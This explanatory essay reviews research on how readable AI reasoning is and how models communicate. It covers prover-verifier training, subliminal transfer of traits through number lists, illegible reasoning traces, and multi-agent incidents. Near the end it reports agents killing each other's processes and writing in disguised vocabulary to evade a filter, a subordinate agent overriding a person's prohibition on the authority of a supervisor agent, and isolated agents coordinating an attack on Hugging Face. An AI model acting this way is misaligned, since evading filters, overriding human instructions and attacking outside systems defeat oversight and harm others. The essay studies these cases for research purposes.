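Developers can also train for this kind of readability. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for getting grade-school math problems right. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, an early case of the unreadable written reasoning researchers have since found in other models. People with 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

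The researchers then set up a game between a strong model, the prover, and a weaker one, the verifier. In a typical version the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in pretraining. Each round has two stages:

1. A fresh verifier learns to score solutions so that correct ones get higher scores than incorrect ones. Its examples come from the provers of earlier rounds.
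2. The prover practices in two roles. In the "helpful" role it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the "sneaky" role incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

In the version that worked best, the reward depends on V′, the amount by which a solution's score exceeds the average for the same problem and role. If the score isn't above average, the prover gets −1. Otherwise, it gets V′ for a solution that fits its role (correct if helpful, incorrect if sneaky) and −V′ for one that doesn't. A correct solution with a V′ of 0.5 therefore gets 0.5 in the helpful role and −0.5 in the sneaky one.

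The sneaky prover is meant to keep the verifier from judging by appearances. If the verifier accepts anything with neat formatting, the sneaky prover will learn to write neatly formatted wrong solutions, and the next verifier's training examples will include them. Ideally, the verifier would accept every solution from the helpful prover (completeness) and reject every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write (soundness). The trained verifiers only approximate this, though sneaky provers needed more and more training to fool later ones.

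Over the rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and faster. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and more of them were correct. People got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, whose mistakes had become subtler, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The helpful prover also remained less accurate than the model trained only for right answers, a loss of accuracy the researchers call a "legibility tax".

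The people in this experiment were outside readers, like the outside reconstructors that researchers used to test autoencoders for private codes. A prover and a verifier could in principle learn an odd signal for "this one is correct" that would be useless to anyone else. But people also found the solutions easier to check, which suggests that the prover did not mainly learn such a signal. The result depended on the gap between the models. A verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that people found hard to read, and one with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable.

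### Subliminal learning

In all these experiments, the text helps because of what it is about. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that text can also change a model when its subject is irrelevant, and they called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated their main experiment, which goes like this:

1. Instruct a model, the teacher, to love some animal, such as cats.
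2. Ask it to continue lists of random numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. Throw away any reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. Train a student on about 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student is the same model as the teacher but without the instruction about the animal.
5. Ask the student about its favorite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal. In one of the replications, which used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, a preference for dolphins didn't transfer at all, but the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. That was the best result with the model's usual opening instruction, which tells it that it is Qwen. When the researchers told the student during both training and testing that it was ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9%. When they trained it as ChatGPT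 but tested it as Qwen, the figure was at most about 1%.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues also put the numbers in a model's prompt instead of training the model on them, and separately asked language models to look for a hidden theme. Neither method revealed the animal.

Cloud and colleagues also had little success when the teacher and the student were different base models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that transfer between different models does occur, though it is usually much weaker. They used small Pythia and OLMo models and compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table gives the share of students that favored the animal more than every control did, and how much these students gained over their matched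 controls.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain of those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The failure of transfer across models is therefore only partial. A few unrelated pairs had large gains, up to 61 points. Transfer was also more reliable when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished lists of numbers. But those include the probabilities of animal words such as "bear" and "dog", and removing animal words from the comparison sharply reduced the effect.

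### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why copies should be especially susceptible. Its core takes only a few lines.

Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same weights, θ₀. Let f(θ) be the list of outputs that a network with weights θ gives for the number prompts. Let J be the Jacobian of f at θ₀, a table of how fast each output changes with each weight. The teacher acquires its preference through a small change, a, in its weights. This also shifts its outputs for the number prompts by approximately Ja.

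The student trains to match the teacher's shifted outputs, by reducing

L(θ) = ½‖f(θ) − f(θ₀ + a)‖².

At the start, the student's outputs differ from the teacher's by −Ja, so the slope of L with respect to the weights is −JᵀJa. Training moves the weights against the slope. With a learning rate of η, the first step changes the student's weights by

b = ηJᵀJa.

The inner product of the two changes is then

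a·b = ηaᵀJᵀJa = η‖Ja‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's weights never move against the teacher's change in weights, even though the student trains only on numbers. If the teacher's change was a small step toward loving cats, the student's step will, to a first approximation, either move it toward loving cats too or leave its attitude to cats unchanged.

For example, suppose a network has two weights and one output, J is (1, 2), and the teacher's change is (0.3, 0.1). The output rises by 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the student's step is η × (0.5, 1). The inner product of the student's step and the teacher's change is η × (0.15 + 0.1) = 0.25η, which is positive. If the teacher's change had been (0.2, −0.1), the output would not have changed and the student's step would have been zero.

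A student with different starting weights might have an output that responds to its two weights at rates of −1 and 2. Even if it begins with the same output as the original teacher, training it to match the rise of 0.5 moves its weights by η × (−0.5, 1). The inner product of this change with the teacher's is −0.05η, so the student moves slightly away from the teacher's change. The proof requires the teacher and student to have the same Jacobian J, and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) also starts from the fact that two networks with the same starting weights have identical Jacobians.

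The theorem covers only one small step, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee that later steps will stay aligned. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. In most experiments, as *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes, the preference comes from an instruction or from numbers added to the teacher's internal states, neither of which changes the weights. Even when the inner product is above zero, it may be far too small to change the student's favorite animal.

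Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, tested how much a student model's learning depends on which of the teacher's outputs it sees. In one experiment, the teacher was a small network that learned to recognize handwritten digits and had six extra outputs with no task. A student with the same starting weights saw only random noise and learned to match the teacher's extra outputs. It became nearly as good as the teacher at recognizing digits.

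In another experiment, the teacher had learned to confuse trousers with sandals, and the student saw only digits and matched only the teacher's outputs for digits. One type of small network picked up about 41% of the teacher's confusion and another type almost none, though both had started from the same weights as their teachers. In terms of the theorem, starting from the same weights doesn't help if Ja is close to zero, because then the outputs don't reflect the change.

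### What in the numbers carries the preference

Researchers disagree about how subliminal learning works in language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier proposals. Zur and colleagues suggested that some number tokens are entangled with animal words, so that making a model more likely to write "owl" also makes it more likely to write a certain number. Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect persists without the entangled tokens, and traced it to the relatively few places where teachers with different favorite animals would write different numbers.

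Blank and colleagues argue that the instruction to love cats acts much like adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the teacher's internal states. This vector makes the teacher talk about cats, but it also has side effects on which numbers the teacher writes. A student trained on those numbers learns a similar vector because doing so helps it reproduce the side effects, and the vector makes the student talk about cats too. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Undoing the change along the corresponding vector in the student removed more than half. The same vector would have different side effects in a different model, which would explain why transfer between models is weak.

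This explanation may be incomplete. Hadley and Gultepe found that students imitated a steering vector when the researchers had biased the teacher with one, but not when they had used an instruction, even though the preference transferred at least as well with an instruction. Blank and colleagues ran their main experiments on other models, which may account for some of the disagreement. But they also tested Llama 3.1 8B, one of Hadley and Gultepe's two models, and found that preferences transferred better when a steering vector could produce them.

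Hadley and Gultepe also tested whether the numbers depend on meaningful associations. For example, a model that favors cats might write more nines because cats supposedly have nine lives. Adding random noise to the model's weights should blur such associations and weaken the effect. Instead, when the same noisy model served as both teacher and student, the effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in Google's Gemma 2B and 1.3 in Llama 3.1 8B. Hadley and Gultepe conclude that a key role is played by accidental connections in the weights, which a copy of the teacher shares and other models don't.

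In some small models, number frequencies alone can reproduce much of the effect. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Other researchers had found that shuffling the numbers largely destroys the effect in bigger models, so the order probably matters more there.

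The training method also matters. Nief and colleagues found the effect when they trained a limited set of added weights, a common shortcut known as LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues found it when training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't always necessary, though it may be for the models Nief's team used.

### Being changed by a text and understanding it

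A student model trained on numbers written by a model that favors a particular animal, such as wolves or cats, reliably comes to favor the same animal. It seems wrong to say that the student understood the numbers, even though this result would look like success by the standards of many experiments on communication.

This doesn't seem to be only because the student trained on the text, whereas the weak models in the transfer experiments read it in a prompt. Models also learn English by training on text, and that training lets them use messages they have never seen before. Training on the numbers doesn't seem to give the student any such ability.

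Understanding a preference doesn't require sharing it. If you tell a friend that you love wolves, she learns something about you, even if she still prefers cats. The student, by contrast, acquires the teacher's preference without, as far as anyone has found, attributing it to the teacher. A model that only reads the numbers can't name the animal, so it can't report the preference, doubt it or decide to ignore it.

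The numbers carry information about the teacher, and with enough labeled lists an outsider could probably learn to tell wolf numbers from cat numbers. This is natural meaning in Grice's sense, as when spots mean measles, and not the kind of meaning a private code has for the people who share it. A copy of the teacher can pick up a trait from the numbers without understanding them, just as a child can catch measles from another child without understanding the spots.

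The weak models that read half of a strong model's argument and finish it needn't share its weights or even come from the same company, and what they write depends on both the problem and the steps they have read. This is better evidence of understanding, but it isn't conclusive, because a weak model might recognize a familiar type of problem from the first few lines and ignore the rest. To rule this out, one could change a number in the problem after the strong model has written half of its reasoning, and tell the weak model about the change. A weak model that understood the argument should correct the steps that the new number affects and keep the others.

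One could also test directly whether a student comes to understand the numbers. One could train it on numbers from a teacher that prefers cats, then put numbers from a teacher that prefers wolves in its prompt and ask which animal their author prefers. If training has only changed the student's own preference, it should answer "cat" or guess. If it answers "wolf", and also answers correctly for animals that were not in its training, it has learned to use the numbers as evidence about another model.

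## Observations of models in training and in use

People found some of the strangest machine writing by reading what models had produced during training or use. Reading transcripts can show that something happens and, with enough transcripts, how often. It can't show what a strange passage does for the model that wrote it, or for a model that reads it, because nobody has changed the passage while keeping everything else the same. Researchers can make such changes when they feed one model's text to another.

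### A card puzzle in Claude Mythos 5's reasoning

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* for them (June 2026) describes the model's written reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier Claude models. This is usually due to jargon or a telegraphic style, but in rare cases a passage is almost completely illegible. People who tried the model before its release also complained of dense writing, so the problem may extend beyond its reasoning.

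Anthropic had other Claude models summarize several hundred thousand transcripts from training, and researchers reviewed the summaries and some of the transcripts. The illegible passages they found came from a few training environments in which the model worked on a problem for a long time. The model began using invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis, then typically returned to a more normal style shortly before using a tool or replying to a person.

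The worst examples came from a card puzzle. Near the end of training, in most episodes with long reasoning, the model's reasoning began in understandable language and gradually became incomprehensible. Anthropic published part of one episode, a dense block of card symbols, arrows, hyphens and skulls. The puzzle resembles FreeCell, a solitaire game in which players build columns of cards in descending order and alternating colors, and can park single cards in a few spaces called cells. Someone who knows those rules can work out quite a lot of the passage. The table explains one short part of it.

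| Fragment | Probable meaning |
|---|---|
| {6♠}+2 | The six of spades is in a cell, and two cells are free. |
| +9♥-(t1-dig):-{6♠ 9♥}+1 | Digging into column 1 puts the nine of hearts in a cell, which leaves one free. |
| +4♣-(t2-dig):-{6♠ 9♥ 4♣}-FULL | Digging into column 2 puts the four of clubs in the last cell. |
| NEED:-t6-dig | The next step is to dig into column 6. |
| 9♦8♠→10♣-✓-no-cell | The nine of diamonds and the eight of spades can go onto the ten of clubs without using a cell. |
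| 8♥→CELL-✗-FULL | The eight of hearts has to go into a cell, but there is no room. |

This is an ordinary argument that a plan won't work, and the notation is consistent. The number after the plus sign falls by one each time a card enters a cell, so the puzzle apparently has three cells.

A reader can even find a possible mistake in the passage. In FreeCell, if no column is empty, a player can move one more card at a time than there are empty cells. Elsewhere in the passage, the model seems to apply this rule and concludes that it can move only one card at a time when the cells are full. If that limit applies here, it can't move the nine of diamonds and the eight of spades together unless it has an empty column or somewhere else to put the eight.

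Other parts are harder to interpret. The skulls seem to mark dead ends, and "verdammt" is German for "damn", but it isn't clear which cards make up "the chunk" or what a "rotator" is. Some of this might become clear to someone who had the starting layout and the earlier reasoning. The passage is more like a person's hurried notes than a private language in Wittgenstein's sense, because a reader can check it against the cards.

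The passage doesn't show that the model needed this notation. It might have solved just as many puzzles in plain English, perhaps with longer reasoning. One could test this by having fresh copies of the model continue from the dense notes, from a plain English translation, or from equally dense notes about a different deal. If the copies did equally well with the original notes and the translation, but worse with the notes about a different deal, they would be using the content and wouldn't need the notation.

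The return to normal language also does not show that the model can translate its notes. The model may only be stating its final moves, which it could do without explaining how it found them.

### What later system cards report

In Anthropic's automated behavioral audit, one model questions another in thousands of simulated situations, and a third scores the transcripts for several dozen traits. One of these is illegible thinking, which the *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (September 2026) defines as "un-human-like thinking text that is difficult to follow".

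In June, Mythos 5 scored clearly higher on this trait than the three earlier Claude models that Anthropic compared it with. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, quoted in *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses*, also reports some increase over other recent models and describes the passages as highly compressed but generally not inscrutable. The trend had partly reversed by September, when Mythos 5.1 was slightly less legible than Claude Opus 5 but more legible than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5.

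Mythos 5.1 also outperformed Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's capability tests, so a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to read. It's unclear from the scores why legibility improved, because a new model differs from the old one in many ways.

Some oddities are also less serious than they look. While investigating whether someone had tampered with its experiment files, Mythos 5 wrote a Chinese word in the middle of an English sentence. The word means "prove", which fits because the model was citing a backup file as proof of an earlier count. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that about 0.55% of the tokens in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5, and that these words often fit the English around them. Such sentences would be hard to follow for a reader who knows only English, but probably not for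 another language model.

Whether a text counts as legible also depends on the measure. Anthropic's judge checks for text that is hard to follow, while Roytburg and colleagues use transfer utility, which measures how much the text helps a weaker model. The card-game notes would presumably do badly with the judge but might still help a model working on the same puzzle.

### Does illegible reasoning help?

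Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score how illegible the reasoning of 14 models was. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent answers. The reasoning of Claude models was more legible. Reasoning was less legible on harder questions, and larger models' reasoning was usually less legible than that of smaller models with the same kind of training.

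Jose then cut off the reasoning where it became illegible, so the model had to answer using only the readable part. Its accuracy fell by 53%. The model was QwQ, according to *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a post from April 2026.

The drop suggests that QwQ relied on something in the missing part, but not necessarily the illegible text. Cutting the reasoning short also removes any later readable steps and leaves the model less text in which to work out the answer. A better control would cut readable reasoning of the same length at the same depth. In a later experiment, QwQ received complete pieces of reasoning and then answered. It was right more often after less legible reasoning, but this difference disappeared after controlling for length, which makes it more likely that much of the benefit came from longer reasoning.

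Another of Jose's experiments used 100 attempts at each of 100 questions. More legible reasoning was associated with better answers on some questions and worse answers on others, with very little correlation overall.

### The dispute over R1

R1's results have held up less well. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a research note by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, describes a rerun of Jose's test with the same code. In the test, R1 answers 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, without the usual answer choices. Jose used a copy of R1 hosted by a company called Targon, and nostalgebraist used one hosted by another company, Novita.

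| | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |
| Incorrect answers on questions where Targon's reasoning was least legible | 78% | 48% |

None of the reasoning from Novita scored above 5, while Jose had reported scores above 7 for 29.4% of the original examples. Both companies seem to have used the same compressed format for the model's weights, so compression doesn't explain the difference.

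In the last row of the table, Novita's copy also did worse than usual on the questions where Targon's reasoning was least legible, so those questions were evidently harder. But it did much better on them than Targon's copy, so their difficulty can't explain all of Targon's wrong answers. Most likely, Targon had set up the model badly and some of the model's reasoning there was broken.

Jose found this convincing and accepted that the paper didn't provide good evidence for some of its claims. He was still interested in its evidence that models make some use of illegible reasoning. He also thought the QwQ results probably depended less on which company ran the model, though he wasn't confident. He pointed out that illegible reasoning could help a model while being worse than readable reasoning would have been. Nostalgebraist agreed, and had meant only that the illegible text didn't beat a readable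 alternative.

*What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports another failed attempt to reproduce the R1 result. GPT-4o gave consistent scores when it rated the same texts again, but scores differed between judge models. The judge also marked down reasoning that a monitor could still understand, such as when the model switched languages coherently or was merely confused about the chemistry.

These results don't establish what reasoning looks like when nobody tries to keep it readable, because DeepSeek deliberately made R1's reasoning easier to read than R1-Zero's. R1-Zero would be a better test, but Jose's score for it may have the same problem as his score for R1.

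### The odd words in OpenAI's o3

OpenAI's models provide stronger examples. Apollo Research and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, both found illegible passages in the models' reasoning, such as "parted disclaim marinade", followed by readable answers. The best-known case is o3, which wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". On science questions, it used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as the word appears in ordinary web text. The odd words were more common on these questions than in tests of whether the model would scheme, so they weren't limited to situations where it might have had something to hide.

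One proposal is that models use such words as a useful shorthand, because training often penalizes long reasoning. But text that looks compressed doesn't always use fewer tokens. DeepSeek's V3.2 abbreviates the names of animals in logic puzzles, yet "Dog" is one token and its abbreviation, "Dg", is two. One passage with abbreviations used 92 tokens and would have used 89 with full words. V3.2 seems to be imitating the way people write notes. It's also hard to see how "disclaim disclaim" would save tokens.

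Other researchers think the meanings of words drift during training. If training rewards only the final answer, nothing keeps a word like "overshadow" tied to its usual meaning, so its meaning can change slowly, as speech does in an isolated group of people. Versions of o3 from before its safety training already used some familiar words in new ways but didn't get stuck repeating them, which supports this view.

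The words may also be a leftover habit. When a model gets an answer right, training tends to make everything it wrote along the way more likely, including words that contributed nothing. An OpenAI model once wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times before moving on, which is hard to explain as an efficient way of thinking. Safety training seems to have made such repetition more common in o3, so the repetition and the changes in meaning may have different causes.

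Useless words might also help because each extra token gives the model another pass through the network, which it might use to work on the problem whatever the token is. The explanations imply different results if someone edited the words in the middle of o3's reasoning and let it continue.

| What the odd words are | Swap them for other odd words | Delete them | Put plain English in their place |
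|---|---|---|---|
| Useful shorthand | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds, but the text gets longer |
| Familiar words with new meanings | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds at about the same length |
| Leftover habit | No change | No change | There is nothing to translate |
| Extra time to compute | No change | Accuracy falls | There is nothing to translate |

Even this experiment could mislead. Removing the words makes the reasoning look unusual, and a model may do worse for that reason alone. Lowe and colleagues warned of the same problem with switching off an agent's messages. Outside researchers can't do the experiment on o3, since OpenAI doesn't give them access to its reasoning.

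Researchers who think o3's language was an accident of its training point out that models from Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others, including some more capable than o3, write much more ordinary English. Critics reply that developers may have trained those models to keep their reasoning readable. This is a reasonable reply, but it also weakens the critics' case. If unknown training could explain any readable model, then readable models are weak evidence about whether drift happens by default, and o3 is an example from only one model family. Training on readable examples may not always work either, since o3's safety training seems to have made its reasoning less readable.

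### Writing a word and reading it

Some people have given models odd words from OpenAI models' reasoning as input, and the models seem confused by them. This looks like evidence that the words are meaningless, since we would expect a model to understand "marinade" if the word had a settled meaning for it.

The reply is that a model's reading of a prompt is separate from its reasoning. The network processes both as tokens, but markers distinguish the user's text from the model's reasoning, and training may have given "marinade" a role only in that reasoning. People can also use a word correctly without being able to define it. Similarly, when researchers at Anthropic changed a model's internal state so that it called a Spanish passage French, it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A model's answers about a word may therefore depend on different internal states from those it uses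 to write it.

I think the reply successfully defends the claim that o3 may use these words. But it gives much less support to the claim that another machine could understand them, because another machine would normally receive o3's reasoning as input. If even a copy of o3 couldn't use the words as input, they would be unintelligible to the reader despite being useful to the writer. One could test this by giving a copy the same unfinished reasoning twice, once in the user's message and once as if the copy had written it. If the odd words helped only in the second case, the copy's ability to use them would depend on how it received them.

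### Conversations between models

When two models talk, each reads the other's words as input. In 2025, Anthropic connected pairs of Claude Opus 4 instances and gave them open-ended prompts, such as one telling them they had complete freedom. In 90% to 100% of conversations, they soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had moved to themes such as cosmic unity. Many included Sanskrit, emojis or nearly blank messages.

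When two model instances drift into warm, philosophical conversation, the cause may be a slight tendency in each that the other amplifies, rather than mutual understanding. To test how much the partner's messages matter, one could replace them with warm messages from a different conversation. If the remaining instance followed the same path, it would be responding to the general tone and not to anything specific its partner had written.

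Gibberlink, which became famous in February 2025, is a simpler case. In a video, two voice assistants discuss a hotel booking in English, discover that they are both AI systems and switch to rapid beeping. Two developers, Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko, had built the switch at a hackathon, though many viewers thought the machines had invented a language. The beeps come from GGWave, an existing program that turns text into sound. It splits the text's data into four-bit groups and sends six at a time, each as a tone with its own set of 16 possible frequencies, for a total of 96. Anyone with the program can turn the sound back into the original text, so the assistants had changed only how they transmitted their messages, not the language they used.

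### Agents that work side by side

Agents sometimes misunderstand each other or don't realize that another agent is involved. Anthropic describes a case in which a faulty setup placed several Mythos 5 agents in the same workspace while they were solving math problems. They began shutting down each other's processes. Some wrongly concluded that an automatic filter was reacting to keywords in their reasoning, and decided to write in what they called a "disguised vocabulary".

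The agents produced the text while trying to get around a filter that wasn't causing the problem. This was clear from the rest of the transcript, but someone who saw only the text might have taken it for a secret code between the agents. Having that context is one advantage of observing agents in detail. But this was a single case, so it doesn't show how often agents make such mistakes.

In another case, a supervising agent told a subordinate to edit a running job. Both had noted in their reasoning that a person had told them not to, but the subordinate cited the supervisor's instruction as approval. It understood what the supervisor wanted well enough to do it, but was wrong about whether the supervisor had the authority to approve the edit.

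The OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 communicated on a far larger scale. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to FIE UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, an Argentine summary, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another shared more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack. METR reports that the agents used the message board to coordinate the attack, which lasted several days.

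According to Redwood Research, the agents worked on projects together and developed technologies for communicating and coordinating. They probably could not have done so for several days without using the content of each other's messages. Their exchanges went well beyond two Claude instances thanking each other, because the agents had work to do and could build on each other's findings.

The number of agents that joined the attack is weaker evidence, because copies of one model with similar tasks may well have the same idea independently, and a single model accounted for about 95% of the activity. For the same reason, the incident provides little evidence about whether unrelated machines would understand each other.

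Investigators could compare agents that had read a particular message with agents at the same stage that hadn't, but the readers might have been more interested in the project to begin with. A more convincing test would be to rerun some of the agents in a closed simulation, with a false detail in one message, and see whether they acted on it, ignored it or corrected it. The investigators couldn't run this test for most of the activity, because they had no access to the model responsible for it.
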